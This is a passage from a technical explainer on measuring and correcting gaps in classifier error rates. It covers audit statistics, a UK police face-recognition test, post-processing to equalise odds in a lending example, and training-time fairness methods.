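√(0.8 × 0.2 / 600 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 0.038.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from 0.125 to 0.275. Intervals calculated this way contain the true gap in about 95% of samples. The interval for the false positive gap runs from about 0.05 to 0.15.

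With a tenth of the applicants and the same rates, the interval for the true positive gap would run from about −0.04 to 0.44. An auditor could not rule out either a gap of zero or one twice as large as the estimate. A gap that is "not statistically significant" does not show that the lender treats the groups equally. To show that a gap is smaller than 0.1, the auditor needs an interval that lies entirely between −0.1 and 0.1. Singh and colleagues note that a company checking its own model might therefore reverse the usual test and presume the model is unfair until the data show otherwise.

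### How many people an audit needs

Only repayers count towards the true positive gap, so the lender's effective sample is 800 people, not 1,500. The 200 repayers in group B account for 82% of the squared standard error, so even unlimited data on group A would only narrow the interval to between 0.13 and 0.27.

Singh and colleagues give a formula for planning the sample. For the true positive rate, each group has a variance per applicant of

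V = TPR × (1 − TPR) / base rate.

Dividing by the base rate allows for the applicants who turn out not to be repayers. V is 0.27 for group A and 0.60 for group B. If s is the share of the sample that comes from group A, the number of applicants needed is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (V_A / s + V_B / (1 − s)) / (expected gap − tolerance)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of the expected size. If the auditor expects a gap of 0.2 and wants to show that it is above zero, the audit needs about 430 applicants when two-thirds are from group A. The total is smallest, at about 330, when the group sizes are in proportion to the square roots of V_A and V_B, which here means 40% from group A and 60% from group B. Taking extra applicants from group B does not bias the result, because each rate is calculated from one group only.

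Showing that the gap is above 0.1 takes four times as many people, or about 1,300 with the best split and 1,730 with two-thirds from group A. The lender's 1,500 would therefore give a bit less than an 80% chance of showing this. In an income-prediction example, Singh and colleagues found that testing for a true positive gap took about 1.6 times as many people as testing for demographic parity.

The formula requires the rates that the audit is meant to measure. The auditor has to guess them from earlier audits, the training data or a small pilot, so the result is only approximate.

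### Many small groups

Combining race, sex and age can produce dozens of groups, some with only a handful of people. Fairlearn measures the gap across several groups by subtracting the lowest rate from the highest. This gap tends to grow with the number of groups, even when their true rates are equal, because more groups make unusually high or low measured rates more likely. Suppose a lender's true positive rate is really 80% in every group and the auditor has a sample of 50 people who repaid from each. By chance alone, the gap will average about 6 points with two groups, 17 with ten and 28 with a hundred.

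In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) examined six ways of summarising differences among many groups and found that all of them exaggerate the differences. A model can therefore look more unequal by language than by age just because there are more languages than age bands. A developer who believes the inflated figure may give up accuracy to fix a gap that doesn't exist. Dropping the small groups would reduce the noise, but it would also mean ignoring people who may already be marginalised.

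Their remedy uses the variance of the rates across groups, because its bias has a simple formula:

expected measured variance = true variance + average sampling variance of the groups' rates.

If every group has 50 repayers and a true rate of 80%, the sampling variance of each group's measured rate is 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032. The measured variance between groups will then average 0.0032, even though the true variance is zero. Subtracting an estimate of the sampling variance corrects this.

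Calculating an interval for the corrected figure is harder. Analysts commonly use the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the existing data, with replacement, to see how much the answer varies. But the data already contain sampling noise, and redrawing adds more, so the analyst has to subtract nearly twice as much. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 equal groups with the same true performance. With no correction or a single correction, the 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance in 1,000 runs. With the double correction, 99.7% of them did.

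The correction also changed the conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier on American census records to predict who earned more than $50,000. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences in true positive rates by race and by age, but the double-corrected intervals included zero. The rates may still have differed. The smallest age group made up 0.1% of the test data, too little to tell whether its rate differed from the others.

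### Better estimates from few records

The usual confidence interval is unreliable for very small groups. If a group has four repayers and the lender approves them all, the formula gives a rate of 100% with a standard error of zero, even though four people are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, use a Bayesian method for such groups. It starts from a prior, a distribution of the rates considered plausible before seeing the data, and updates it with the counts. If every approval rate is equally plausible beforehand, four approvals out of four give a 95% interval from 48% to 99%. To get an interval for a gap, the analyst draws many pairs of rates from the updated distributions and takes the middle 95% of the differences. They use this method when any of the four counts of decisions by group is below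 30, and the usual formula otherwise. They worked out this approach for demographic parity, then proved a general result that extends the large-sample formula to other measures.

They also calculated when a group is too small to test. If a classifier refuses 90% of people overall, the test can detect that a group is worse off only if the group has at least 35 members, even if all of them are refused.

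Ferrara and colleagues propose replacing hand-picked tolerances with tests of statistical significance. This stops auditors from treating a gap among ten people like a gap among 10,000, but they still have to decide how large a gap matters. With a hundred times as many applicants, a gap of one percentage point in the lender's true positive rates would usually be statistically significant. Comparing the whole confidence interval with a tolerance accounts for both the sample size and the size of the gap.

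Another way to narrow the interval is to use people whose outcomes nobody has recorded. In medicine, a specialist can take 2 to 15 minutes to label one image, so a hospital may have a few hundred labelled cases and many thousands of unlabelled ones. Gao and Gronsbell use the labelled cases to model the probability of a positive outcome in each group, given the classifier's score and decision and other facts about the patient. They then apply the model to the unlabelled cases and count each person as a fraction equal to the predicted probability. In lending, for example, an applicant with a 70% chance of repaying adds 0.7 to the count of all repayers and, if approved, also adds 0.7 to the count of approved repayers.

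If the model includes the score and the decision as the method specifies, the estimated gap is right in large samples even when the model is wrong about individuals. In two health audits, the method cut the variance by about half, as doubling the labelled cases would have done. But the method requires the labelled cases to be a random sample. It can't fill in outcomes for the people a lender refused, because the lender didn't choose them at random.

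### Numerical settings

Two auditors with the same model and records can get different results because their computers may round numbers differently. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) measures how much this matters.

In one test, a language model with 24 billion parameters used survey records from 20,000 Californians to predict whether each person was employed. With 32-bit arithmetic, the larger of the two gaps between men and women was 0.0515, just above the study's tolerance of 0.05. With an 8-bit format that operators use to run models more cheaply, the gap was 0.0394, so the model passed. The 8-bit version also classified 54% of people as employed, compared with 45% for the 32-bit version.

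The 8-bit version was not shown to be fairer, since the 95% interval for the change in the gap included zero. It also rounds the model's stored weights, which makes it a slightly different model. When Zhang and Chu kept the weights the same and changed only the arithmetic, a few decisions near the threshold changed, but no verdicts changed in their planned main tests. One verdict changed when they weighted the records to represent the population, as a demographic parity gap rose from 0.04999 to just over 0.05.

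At the thresholds fixed in advance, every pass-or-fail verdict that changed with the settings had a sampling interval that included the tolerance. In the employment test, the interval for the original gap ran from 0.033 to 0.070, so it was already unclear under the original settings whether the gap exceeded the tolerance. Zhang and Chu call their tolerance a diagnostic criterion, not a standard of fairness. They want auditors to declare the permitted settings in advance and report the range of results across them separately from the sampling interval. The auditor should choose the settings, since a company that chose its own could pick ones that let it pass.

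### A British test of police face recognition

British police use face recognition to compare images of unknown suspects, often from CCTV or phones, with about 19 million custody photographs. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the Cognitec software the police were using.

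The laboratory used photographs of 401 people from acting agencies and the police cadets, who had stated their own ethnicity and gender. Of these, 98 were Asian, 111 black, 168 white and 24 of mixed or other ethnicity. The database held about 180,000 custody photographs, split evenly among Asian, black and white men and women.

The software ran 3,513 searches for people whose photograph was in the database. The true positive rate is the share of these that returned the right person in the top two matches, with a similarity score above the threshold. It also ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database, and the false positive rate is the share of these that returned anyone above the threshold. Because the laboratory controlled who was in the database, it knew the true outcome of every search.

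Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 cut the overall false positive rate from 32.6% to zero and the true positive rate from 99.8% to 91.9%. The rates by group were as follows, with standard errors in brackets where the laboratory gave them:

| Group | True positive rate, threshold 0.9 | False positive rate, threshold 0.8 | False positive rate, threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 91.9% (0.7) | 2.7% (0.5) | 32.6% |
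| Women | 92.9% (0.9) | 3.8% (0.9) | 41.7% |
| Men | 90.8% (1.1) | 1.5% (0.5) | 23.2% |
| Asian | 97.9% (0.6) | 4.0% (1.1) | 43.7% |
| Black | 86.9% (1.8) | 5.5% (1.5) | 51.0% |
| White | 91.3% (1.0) | 0.04% (0.04) | 11.6% |
| Asian women | 96.9% (1.0) | 3.0% (0.9) | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 99.0% (0.5) | 5.3% (2.2) | 38.6% |
| Black women | 90.1% (2.1) | 9.9% (2.6) | 71.6% |
| Black men | 83.0% (2.9) | 0.4% (0.3) | 26.8% |
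| White women | 92.1% (1.3) | 0.1% (0.1) | 14.9% |
| White men | 90.5% (1.5) | 0.0% (0.0) | 8.4% |
| Aged 12–20 | 90.1% (1.5) | 3.3% (1.2) | 33.8% |
| Aged 21–29 | 92.1% (1.5) | 5.2% (1.5) | 44.5% |
| Aged 30–41 | 93.9% (1.3) | 2.2% (0.6) | 36.9% |
| Aged 42–76 | 91.4% (1.5) | 0.1% (0.1) | 15.7% |

The threshold determines which rates differ between groups. At 0.9 there were no false positives in any group, but the true positive rate was 11 percentage points lower for black people than for Asian people. At 0.8 the true positive rates of the three ethnic groups were within a percentage point of each other, but the false positive rates differed. Comparing ethnic groups alone would have hidden the difference between black women and black men.

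At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 5.5 percentage points higher for black people than for white people, which is within a tolerance of 0.1 (10 percentage points). But the rate for black people was nearly 140 times the rate for white people. The exact ratio is unreliable because the standard error of the white rate is as large as the rate itself, as would happen if every false match involved searches for the same person.

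The standard error for the overall false positive rate is about twice what 3,914 independent searches would give, presumably because each person supplied several photographs. The laboratory ran many significance tests without adjusting for their number. The gap in true positive rates between black and white people (p = 0.033) would no longer be significant after a standard correction for comparing three pairs of ethnic groups, but the gap in false positive rates between white people and the other two groups (p < 0.001) would be.

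A false match harms the person in the database whom the police might wrongly suspect, not the person they were searching for, though both usually belong to the same group. With equal numbers of searches for each group and a threshold of 0.7, black women made up 37% of the top false matches and white men 4%. When the National Physical Laboratory reweighted the searches to match arrest figures, black women's share fell to 9% and white men's rose to 29%. It concluded that whom the police search for can matter more than bias in the algorithm. But black women were still over-represented among the false matches, since they accounted for about 1% of those arrests, compared with 69% for white men.

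Most of the test photographs were clearer than typical CCTV images, and the database was about a hundredth of the size of the real one, so there were fewer chances of a false match. The Home Office reported that, at the setting police used, the software found the right person in over 99% of searches for people in the database. In the test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower, where the gaps in false positive rates appear. The Home Office also said that trained staff check every match. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces had complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

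The software was an old version, and its maker told Biometric Update that later upgrades had greatly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). But Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported that gaps persisted in the industry, based on the American standards agency's September 2026 test results.

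The Home Office has bought a replacement from Idemia. The new software made no errors for any group across a range of thresholds in the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), which used the same photographs. Gaps returned outside that range, and at a much stricter threshold the true positive rate was 97.4% for Asian people, 95.2% for white people and 92.5% for black people.

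The laboratory considers a system equitable if differences between groups are absent, statistically insignificant or inconsequential for the people affected. Accepting any statistically insignificant difference makes small tests easier to pass: the lender in the example would pass if it were tested on only a tenth of its applicants. The test included 60 black women. Even if none of 60 people has a false match, the true share who would have one in a similar test could be as high as 5%.

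## Equalising error rates after training

A lender that has measured a gap in error rates can close it without rebuilding its classifier. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* proposes changing some of the classifier's decisions afterwards, a technique known as post-processing. The new decision may depend only on the old decision or score, the applicant's group and chance. The lender needs past outcomes to work out the adjustment but not to apply it, and it never needs the applicants' other features. It can therefore adjust a score bought from a credit bureau, even if the bureau keeps its formula secret. Penn and Patty describe post-processing of this kind as a standard tool that researchers often use as a first step before pursuing other goals.

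### Adjusting yes-or-no decisions

Suppose the lender has only its original decisions to work with. For each group it can choose two probabilities: k, the chance that an approved applicant keeps the loan, and g, the chance that a refused applicant gains one. The group's new rates are

new TPR = k × TPR + g × (1 − TPR)

new FPR = k × FPR + g × (1 − FPR).

On the ROC graph, these choices fill a parallelogram for each group. Two opposite corners are (0, 0) and (1, 1), the ends of every ROC curve. The third corner is the group's current point, which is (0.2, 0.8) for group A and (0.1, 0.6) for group B. The fourth is the point the lender would reach by reversing every decision, which is (0.8, 0.2) for group A and (0.9, 0.4) for group B. Probabilities between 0 and 1 give the points in between.

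Equalised odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so that point must lie where the two parallelograms overlap. Finding the best one is a linear program, a problem in which both the quantity to minimise and the constraints are linear. If the lender wants as few errors as possible, it has to minimise

800 − 400k_A + 200g_A − 90k_B + 190g_B

subject to

- equal true positive rates: 0.8k_A + 0.2g_A = 0.6k_B + 0.4g_B
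- equal false positive rates: 0.2k_A + 0.8g_A = 0.1k_B + 0.9g_B
- all four probabilities between 0 and 1.

The coefficients come from the lender's table of decisions. For example, the 400 is 480 minus 80, because keeping all of group A's approvals gets 480 repayers right and 80 defaulters wrong. When k is 1 and g is 0 in both groups, the formula gives the lender's current 310 errors.

A linear program has a best solution at a corner of the permitted region, so the lender only needs to compare the three corners on the upper edge of the overlap. Refusing everyone, at (0, 0), makes 800 errors, and approving everyone, at (1, 1), makes 700. The third corner is where the line from (0, 0) to group A's current point crosses the line from group B's current point to (1, 1). It has a false positive rate of 5/32 (15.6%) and a true positive rate of 5/8 (62.5%), and makes about 409 errors, the fewest possible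 within the overlap.

To equalise the error rates, the lender keeps each approval in group A with probability 25/32 and refuses the remaining applicants. In group B, it keeps every approval and also approves each refused applicant with probability 1/16. Neither random draw depends on the applicant's payment history.

The best solution isn't always unique. Awasthi and colleagues note that when half of all applicants would repay, the lender can adopt a more generous policy without changing the number of errors by adding the same amount to all four probabilities, as long as none goes above 1.

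### Who gains and who loses

Equal opportunity drops the requirement that false positive rates be equal. The lender then makes the fewest errors by keeping its decisions for group A and approving half of the group B applicants it had refused. This raises group B's true positive rate to 80%, but it also raises the group's false positive rate to 55%, and the lender makes 405 errors.

It could instead leave group B alone and cut group A's true positive rate to 60% by withdrawing a quarter of its approvals. That makes 410 errors, so the two solutions are almost equally accurate. They are far from equally profitable if a repaid loan earns $300 and a default costs $700:

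| | Original decisions | Equalised odds | Equal opportunity, fewest errors | Equal opportunity, most profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A repayers approved | 480 | 375 | 480 | 360 |
| Group A defaulters approved | 80 | 62.5 | 80 | 60 |
| Group B repayers approved | 120 | 125 | 160 | 120 |
| Group B defaulters approved | 30 | 46.9 | 165 | 30 |
| Errors | 310 | 409 | 405 | 410 |
| Profit | $103,000 | $73,438 | $20,500 | $81,000 |

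(The fractions are averages, since the lender draws lots.)

Under equalised odds, 105 repayers in group A lose their loans and five in group B gain them. Group B also gets about 17 more loans that end in default, which may leave those borrowers worse off than a refusal would have. A lender that maximises profit under equal opportunity does nothing for group B and refuses 120 more repayers in group A.

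The most profitable solution depends on the relative size of the groups. If the lender raised both groups' true positive rates from 60% to 80%, it would gain $22,000 in group A and lose $82,500 in group B. If group A were four times as large, with 4,000 applicants, the lender would gain $88,000 there, more than it would lose in group B, so it would approve more of group B. Equal opportunity is therefore more likely to help a small disadvantaged group than a large one.

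### Adjusting scores

A lender that has a score can do better than approving refused applicants at random, by approving the most promising ones first. Suppose 150 of the 350 people refused in group B scored just below the cutoff, and 60 of them would repay, compared with only 20 of the other 200. Approving two-thirds of these near misses would still raise group B's true positive rate to 80%, but its false positive rate would be 30% instead of 55%.

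With a finer score, the lender could also pick the best of the near misses by lowering group B's threshold. To achieve equal opportunity with scores, the lender gives each group its own threshold, set so that the same share of each group's repayers clears it. As a threshold falls, the true positive rate rises from 0% to 100%, so the lender can match any target rate in every group without a lottery, unless many people share the same score. It then only has to choose the target. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* shows that the cost is a convex function of the target, so its graph has a single valley and a computer can find the lowest point quickly.

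Equalised odds is harder to achieve with thresholds alone, because the groups' false positive rates must match as well. A threshold puts each group at a point on its own ROC curve, and the groups can share a point only where their curves cross. Sometimes two curves meet only at their ends, where the lender refuses or approves everyone. With three or more groups, the curves are unlikely to all cross at one useful point.

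The solution is to use two thresholds in a group and draw lots for the people between them. Suppose group B stays at its current rates of 60% and 10%, and the score gives the lender these options in group A:

| Threshold in group A | Repayers approved | Defaulters approved | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 300 | 20 | 50% | 5% |
| Middle | 380 | 40 | 63% | 10% |
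| Current | 480 | 80 | 80% | 20% |

The middle threshold gives the right false positive rate but too high a true positive rate. So the lender approves everyone above the strict threshold, refuses everyone below the current one, and approves a third of those in between at random. There are 180 repayers and 60 defaulters in between, so this adds 60 repayers and 20 defaulters. The totals, 360 repayers and 40 defaulters, give group A the same rates as group B.

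The lottery makes the decisions in group A less accurate. The middle threshold would have approved 20 more repayers and no more defaulters, but equalised odds rules it out because the score is not accurate enough in group B to match it. Equal opportunity would let the lender keep the benefit of the more accurate score in group A by using a single threshold there that approves 360 repayers and perhaps 35 defaulters.

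Mixing two thresholds can achieve any point on or below a group's ROC curve and above the diagonal, and it also fills in any dents in the curve. Equalised odds therefore allows only the points that lie on or below every group's curve. At each false positive rate, the best true positive rate that all groups can share is the lowest of their separate bests, so the group that the score predicts worst sets the limit for the others, however small that group is.

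### When post-processing is the best method

Adjusting a finished score can work as well as building a classifier from the start to satisfy equalised odds, if the score is the best possible one. Such a score equals the share of people with the same features and group who have the positive outcome. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* proves that some rule using only this score and the applicant's group satisfies equalised odds and is at least as good as any other classifier that does. This holds whatever weight we give each kind of mistake, and also for equal opportunity or any other oblivious criterion.

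The proof starts with any classifier that satisfies the criterion and builds a new rule that uses nothing about the applicant except score and group. For each applicant, the lender picks a stand-in at random from people with the same score and group, runs the original classifier on the stand-in's features, and gives the applicant the result. Because the score already contains everything the features reveal about repayment, the stand-in is exactly as likely to repay as the applicant. The decisions, groups and outcomes therefore have the same joint distribution as before, so the error rates and cost are unchanged.

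Real scores are not the best possible, so the paper also gives an error bound. Let d be the largest difference between the real score and the ideal one in the true or false positive rate, in any group and at any threshold. If no mistake costs more than 1, then

cost with the real score ≤ cost of the best fair classifier + 2√2 × d.

The bound follows from the ROC graph. If neither rate is off by more than d, then by Pythagoras' theorem each group has an available point within √2 × d of the ideal common point. From those points the paper constructs a single point, available to both groups, within 2d of the ideal. Moving a point changes the expected loss by at most √2 times the distance moved. If d is 0.02, the adjusted classifier's error rate is at most 5.7 percentage points above the best achievable, or about 85 more errors among the lender's 1,500 applicants.

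The guarantee has several limits. The ideal score uses group membership, so a score that a lender built without it may be far from ideal, especially if the same features predict repayment differently in different groups. The guarantee also doesn't cover adjustments to yes-or-no decisions, which discard most of the information in a score. It applies only relative to other classifiers that satisfy the criterion and use the same features, so if those features predict repayment badly, even the best fair classifier will be bad.

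### The credit-score study

Hardt, Price and Srebro tested the procedure on the American credit scores from 2003. The data came from the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), which drew on the credit records of 301,536 people. The 2016 paper gives this as the number of scores, but about 20% of the people had none, mostly because they had too few active accounts. The published figures cover 174,047 people with a score, an outcome and one of four racial labels, of whom 133,165 were white and only 7,906 Asian.

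Some of the racial labels are estimates. The labels came from applications for Social Security cards, which before 1981 offered only "White", "Black" and "Other". For people who had applied only before then, the Federal Reserve Board estimated who would have chosen one of the newer categories, such as Hispanic or Asian, from details including country of birth, language preference and the racial make-up of the neighbourhood.

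The study counted people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any account over the next 18 to 24 months. It imagined a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers avoid this, which was the rate at a score of 620. A bad loan then costs about 4.6 times what a good one earns. The lender chose the most profitable thresholds under five rules:

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
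| Any threshold for each race | 100% |
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Requiring equal opportunity reduced the lender's profit by 7.2%, less than a quarter of the reduction under demographic parity. In every racial group, the equal opportunity threshold lay between the most profitable threshold and the one for demographic parity. Demographic parity reversed the disadvantage that creditworthy black people faced under a single threshold.

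The scores were most accurate for white people, who made up most of the market. Equalised odds prevented the lender from using that extra accuracy, so it cost more than twice as much as equal opportunity. Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023) reran the study in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* and found that the Hispanic group had the lowest ROC curve at the best common point. That group needed only a single threshold, while the other three needed lotteries to bring them down to its level. The labels for the Hispanic group are among the least certain in the data, so its curve may be partly a result of the Federal Reserve's guesses.

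Equalised odds also made the lender more cautious than equal opportunity did, so people who would not default found it slightly harder to get a loan in all four groups. The higher cost to the lender therefore did not lead to more credit for reliable borrowers.

These percentages depend on the choice of outcome. The study used default on any account because a higher default rate shows the difference between the two criteria more clearly. At a score of 620, 18% of people defaulted on some account, but the chance of defaulting on a particular new loan was about 2%. The figures illustrate how the rules compare and are not an estimate of what they would cost a real bank.

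### Who bears the cost

Hardt, Price and Srebro claim that their criteria shift the burden of poor prediction from the people a classifier judges to the company using it. Without such a constraint, a lender maximising profit may decide that a small group isn't worth understanding and refuse most of its members. Equal opportunity requires the lender to approve the group's repayers at the same rate as other groups' repayers, even if it can't tell them from the defaulters. It therefore makes bad loans until it learns to tell them apart, and unlike the applicants, it can pay for better data to do so.

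The claim has two parts, and the lending example supports the one about incentives. Suppose the lender could buy data that would let it approve 160 of group B's repayers instead of 120, with the same 30 defaulters. Adjusting only its yes-or-no decisions, it would earn:

| Rule | Profit now | Profit with the new data | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | $103,000 | $115,000 | $12,000 |
| Equal opportunity | $81,000 | $115,000 | $34,000 |
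| Equalised odds | $73,438 | $94,000 | $20,563 |

If the data cost $15,000, the lender would buy them under either criterion but not otherwise.

Hardt and colleagues expect equalised odds to give the stronger incentive in general, because a group's effect on the lender's profit does not shrink with the group's size. If group A had 100,000 applicants and group B still had 500, the best common point would not change, so the lender would refuse 10,500 more of group A's repayers to approve five more of group B's. The lender would have a very strong reason to buy better data on group B, but if it could not buy any, the rule would do great harm for almost no benefit.

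Other models give similar results about incentives. Liao and Naghizadeh find that a firm gains little from correcting biased records on a small group, but gains more once a fairness rule ties that group's threshold to everyone else's. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) describes a job portal that can identify the best majority candidate but cannot tell the minority candidates apart. If the portal ranks purely for its own benefit, minority candidates bear nearly all the harm from its lack of information. The paper's fairness rule, which differs from equalised odds, makes the portal share that harm, so the portal has more to gain from learning about minority candidates.

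These are all calculations of what a rational company would want, and none is based on observations of companies investing in better data. Equalised odds can also weaken the incentive to collect good data. If group B's curve lies below group A's everywhere, the lender earns nothing by predicting group A better, and it could stop collecting some of the data on group A without losing profit.

The claim about who bears the loss is weaker. In the lending example, the company loses money under both criteria, but so do people in group A who would have repaid, and they can't buy better data either. Hardt and colleagues accept that equal opportunity also makes it easier for minority applicants who will default to get loans, and some of those applicants will be worse off as a result.

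Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022), in *One Threshold Doesn’t Fit All*, looked at both kinds of cost using real credit-bureau records. They compared people in lower-income neighbourhoods, where the median income was below 80% of the wider area's, with people everywhere else. They trained models and set thresholds on two years of data, then tested them on later years. In one period, a single threshold approved 91% of non-defaulters in better-off areas and 85% in lower-income ones.

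To protect people in better-off areas, they left that group's threshold unchanged and lowered only the other group's. This avoids the levelling down in the lending example, though it can cost the lender more than adjusting both thresholds. Closing the gap reduced simulated profit by about 0.6% when a default cost four times what a repaid loan earned. That reduction is much smaller than in the 2003 study, but the gap was smaller too.

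In lower-income areas, approved applicants who would repay rose from 58.6% to 68.2% of all residents, and approved applicants who would default rose from 2.3% to 4.1%. More than five people who would repay gained a loan for each one who would default. These figures don't quite fit with the fall in profit, because they imply that profit from lower-income areas rose even with each default counted four times. The approval and profit figures may come from different samples, or one of them may be wrong.

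The study also compared a traditional statistical model for predicting default with a more flexible machine-learning model. The flexible model earned more with equal true positive rates than the traditional model did with no fairness rule. A lender using the traditional model could therefore switch to the flexible one, equalise true positive rates and still increase its profit. It would earn even more by switching without the fairness rule, so the result shows only that the lender could afford the rule.

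Hardt and colleagues advise companies to invest in better features and more data first, and to use post-processing only when that is no longer an option.

### The effects of lotteries

Random draws are hard to defend to the people who lose them. As *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness* (2018) points out, equalised-odds post-processing sets only the probability of changing a decision and picks the individuals at random. In the lending example, an applicant in group A with an excellent record has the same 7 in 32 chance of losing a loan as someone who barely qualified. Applicants could also reapply. If the lender drew again each time, someone in group A whom the classifier approves would have a 95% chance of getting a loan within two attempts, and the error rates would no longer be equal.

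Using scores limits the lottery to people between two thresholds, but it treats everyone in that range alike. Small and colleagues give examples from the 2003 data, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 100. White applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 both had a 50% chance of a loan, although the first was 6.6 times as likely to default. A white applicant with a score of 24.5 had no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25. Some black applicants had a 97.2% chance, which no white applicant could have at any score.

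They propose replacing the steps with a smooth curve, so that the chance of a loan rises gradually with the score. Under the versions they tried, the white applicant with a score of 49.5 was 2.6 to 5.25 times as likely to get a loan as the one with 25. Accuracy and the small remaining gaps in error rates barely changed.

Accuracy stays the same, because a group's error rates and base rate determine how many mistakes the lender makes. Under equalised odds, any scheme that reaches the same common point has the same error rates and so is equally accurate. Favouring higher scores within the old range would by itself make the decisions more accurate than the rule allows. To compensate, the smooth curve that removes the sudden jumps usually has to extend the lottery to more people, giving some chance of refusal to those above the old range or some chance of approval to those below it.

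A lender that objects to lotteries can choose equal opportunity, or it can keep a single threshold in each group and accept a small gap in one of the rates.

### Small samples

The 2016 procedure assumes that the lender knows each group's error rates exactly. In practice, the lender estimates them from records, so the adjustment can fit chance patterns in those records.

Suppose the lender had records on only 20 repayers in group B and had approved ten of them. It would measure a true positive rate of 50% when the real rate is 60%, an ordinary error for a sample that small. Even if it measured everything else correctly, its solution to the linear program would keep about 65% of group A's approvals and approve about 3% of group B's refused applicants. Both groups would have a true positive rate of 52% on the lender's records, so it would believe it had closed the gap. Among new applicants,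 the rate would be 52% in group A and 61% in group B. The original gap of 20 points in group A's favour would have become a gap of nearly 10 points in group B's favour.

The lender therefore has to check the adjustment on fresh data. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) does this by using 30% of its data to train the model, 35% to fit the adjustment and 35% to test it. It also reports the results of an "oracle" that fits the adjustment to the test data. No real lender could do that, but the comparison shows how much worse a method performs when it cannot be fitted to the test data. However, splitting the data leaves fewer people from small groups in each part.

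Post-processing needs less data than training because it estimates only a few numbers. Those numbers are totals for whole groups, so a lender could calculate them without seeing anyone's full record. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* suggests adding random noise to the totals to protect privacy.

*Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested models trained on artificial records designed to hide the details of real people. Equalised-odds post-processing gave stable results at every level of privacy. Pleiss and colleagues' version, which also tries to preserve calibration, was the least stable of the post-processing methods tested.

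### Knowing the applicant's group

The lender has to know each new applicant's group to decide which threshold or lottery to apply. Some organisations don't have this information, and some may not be allowed to use it.

*Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, 2025) presents a method that works whether or not an applicant's group is known at decision time. If the group is unknown, the method uses the applicant's other features to estimate the probability of each combination of group and outcome. Someone might have a 30% chance of being a repayer in group B, for example, and a 25% chance of being a defaulter in group A. The method counts each person towards every combination in proportion to these probabilities, then looks for the decisions that make the fewest mistakes while keeping the estimated gaps in error rates within a chosen limit.

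The method also handles more than two outcomes, though the number of constraints grows quickly. With two groups and three outcomes there are 36, because the method sets an upper and a lower limit for each combination of group, true outcome and prediction. Chzhen and colleagues prove bounds on how far the final error rates can stray from the target with a finite amount of data, whereas the 2016 paper assumed that sampling error was negligible.

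These limits depend on how well the lender can estimate the probabilities. If the features barely predict group, the lender can't treat the groups differently enough to close a large gap, and it may have to make its decisions much less accurate for everyone. The method comes close to using group itself when the features predict it almost perfectly.

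## Equalising error rates during training

Group-specific thresholds require the lender to know every new applicant's group. A lender without this information can instead build the fairness requirement into training, which requires only past borrowers' groups. This can also help when the model is too simple to produce a good score, because post-processing is guaranteed to be optimal only for the best possible score. The lender must be able to retrain the model, so the approach won't work on a score bought from a credit bureau.

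### When adjusting afterwards fails

*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (Woodworth et al., 2017) gives an example in which post-processing does very badly. In a lending version of it, 1,000 people apply from each of two groups. In the first group 950 would repay, and in the second only 50 would. The lender knows each applicant's group and whether their payment record is good or bad. In both groups, 90% of those who would repay have a good record, and 90% of those who would default have a bad one.

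The most accurate yes-or-no rule ignores the payment record, since even someone in the first group with a bad record has a 68% chance of repaying. The rule approves everyone in the first group and refuses everyone in the second, and is wrong about 5% of people. Post-processing can use only the decision and the group, and here the group determines the decision, so it can't tell repayers from defaulters within either group. It can equalise the error rates only by giving everyone the same chance of a loan, and is then wrong half the time. A rule based on the payment record alone satisfies equalised odds and is wrong only 10% of the time.

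Post-processing fails here because the lender discarded its score. The four combinations of group and record have repayment probabilities of about 99%, 68%, 32% and 1%. A lender that kept these probabilities could reproduce the rule based on payment records by setting a threshold of 0.7 in the first group and 0.3 in the second.

Keeping the score doesn't help if the model is too simple. Suppose the lender's model may use only one feature. Training selects group membership, because it predicts repayment slightly better than the payment record does, so the score again contains no other information. Woodworth and colleagues also show that the problem arises with the hinge loss, the training objective of a common classifier called a support vector machine, even when there is no limit on the model's complexity.

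In their solution, the lender first uses half the data to find the most accurate classifier whose gaps in error rates are below a small tolerance. (Requiring exact equality would be too strict. If the data include two repayers from one group and three from the other, a deterministic rule can match their approval rates only at 0% or 100%.) The lender then post-processes that classifier with the other half to shrink any remaining gap. This helps because a flexible model can meet the tolerance on its training data but miss it on new applicants. Post-processing estimates only four probabilities, so it carries much less of that risk.

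The first step is usually impractical. Woodworth and colleagues proved that even getting close to the best fair linear classifier can take exponential time, if a certain logic problem is as hard as computer scientists believe. Practical methods therefore use an approximation.

### Constraining a covariance

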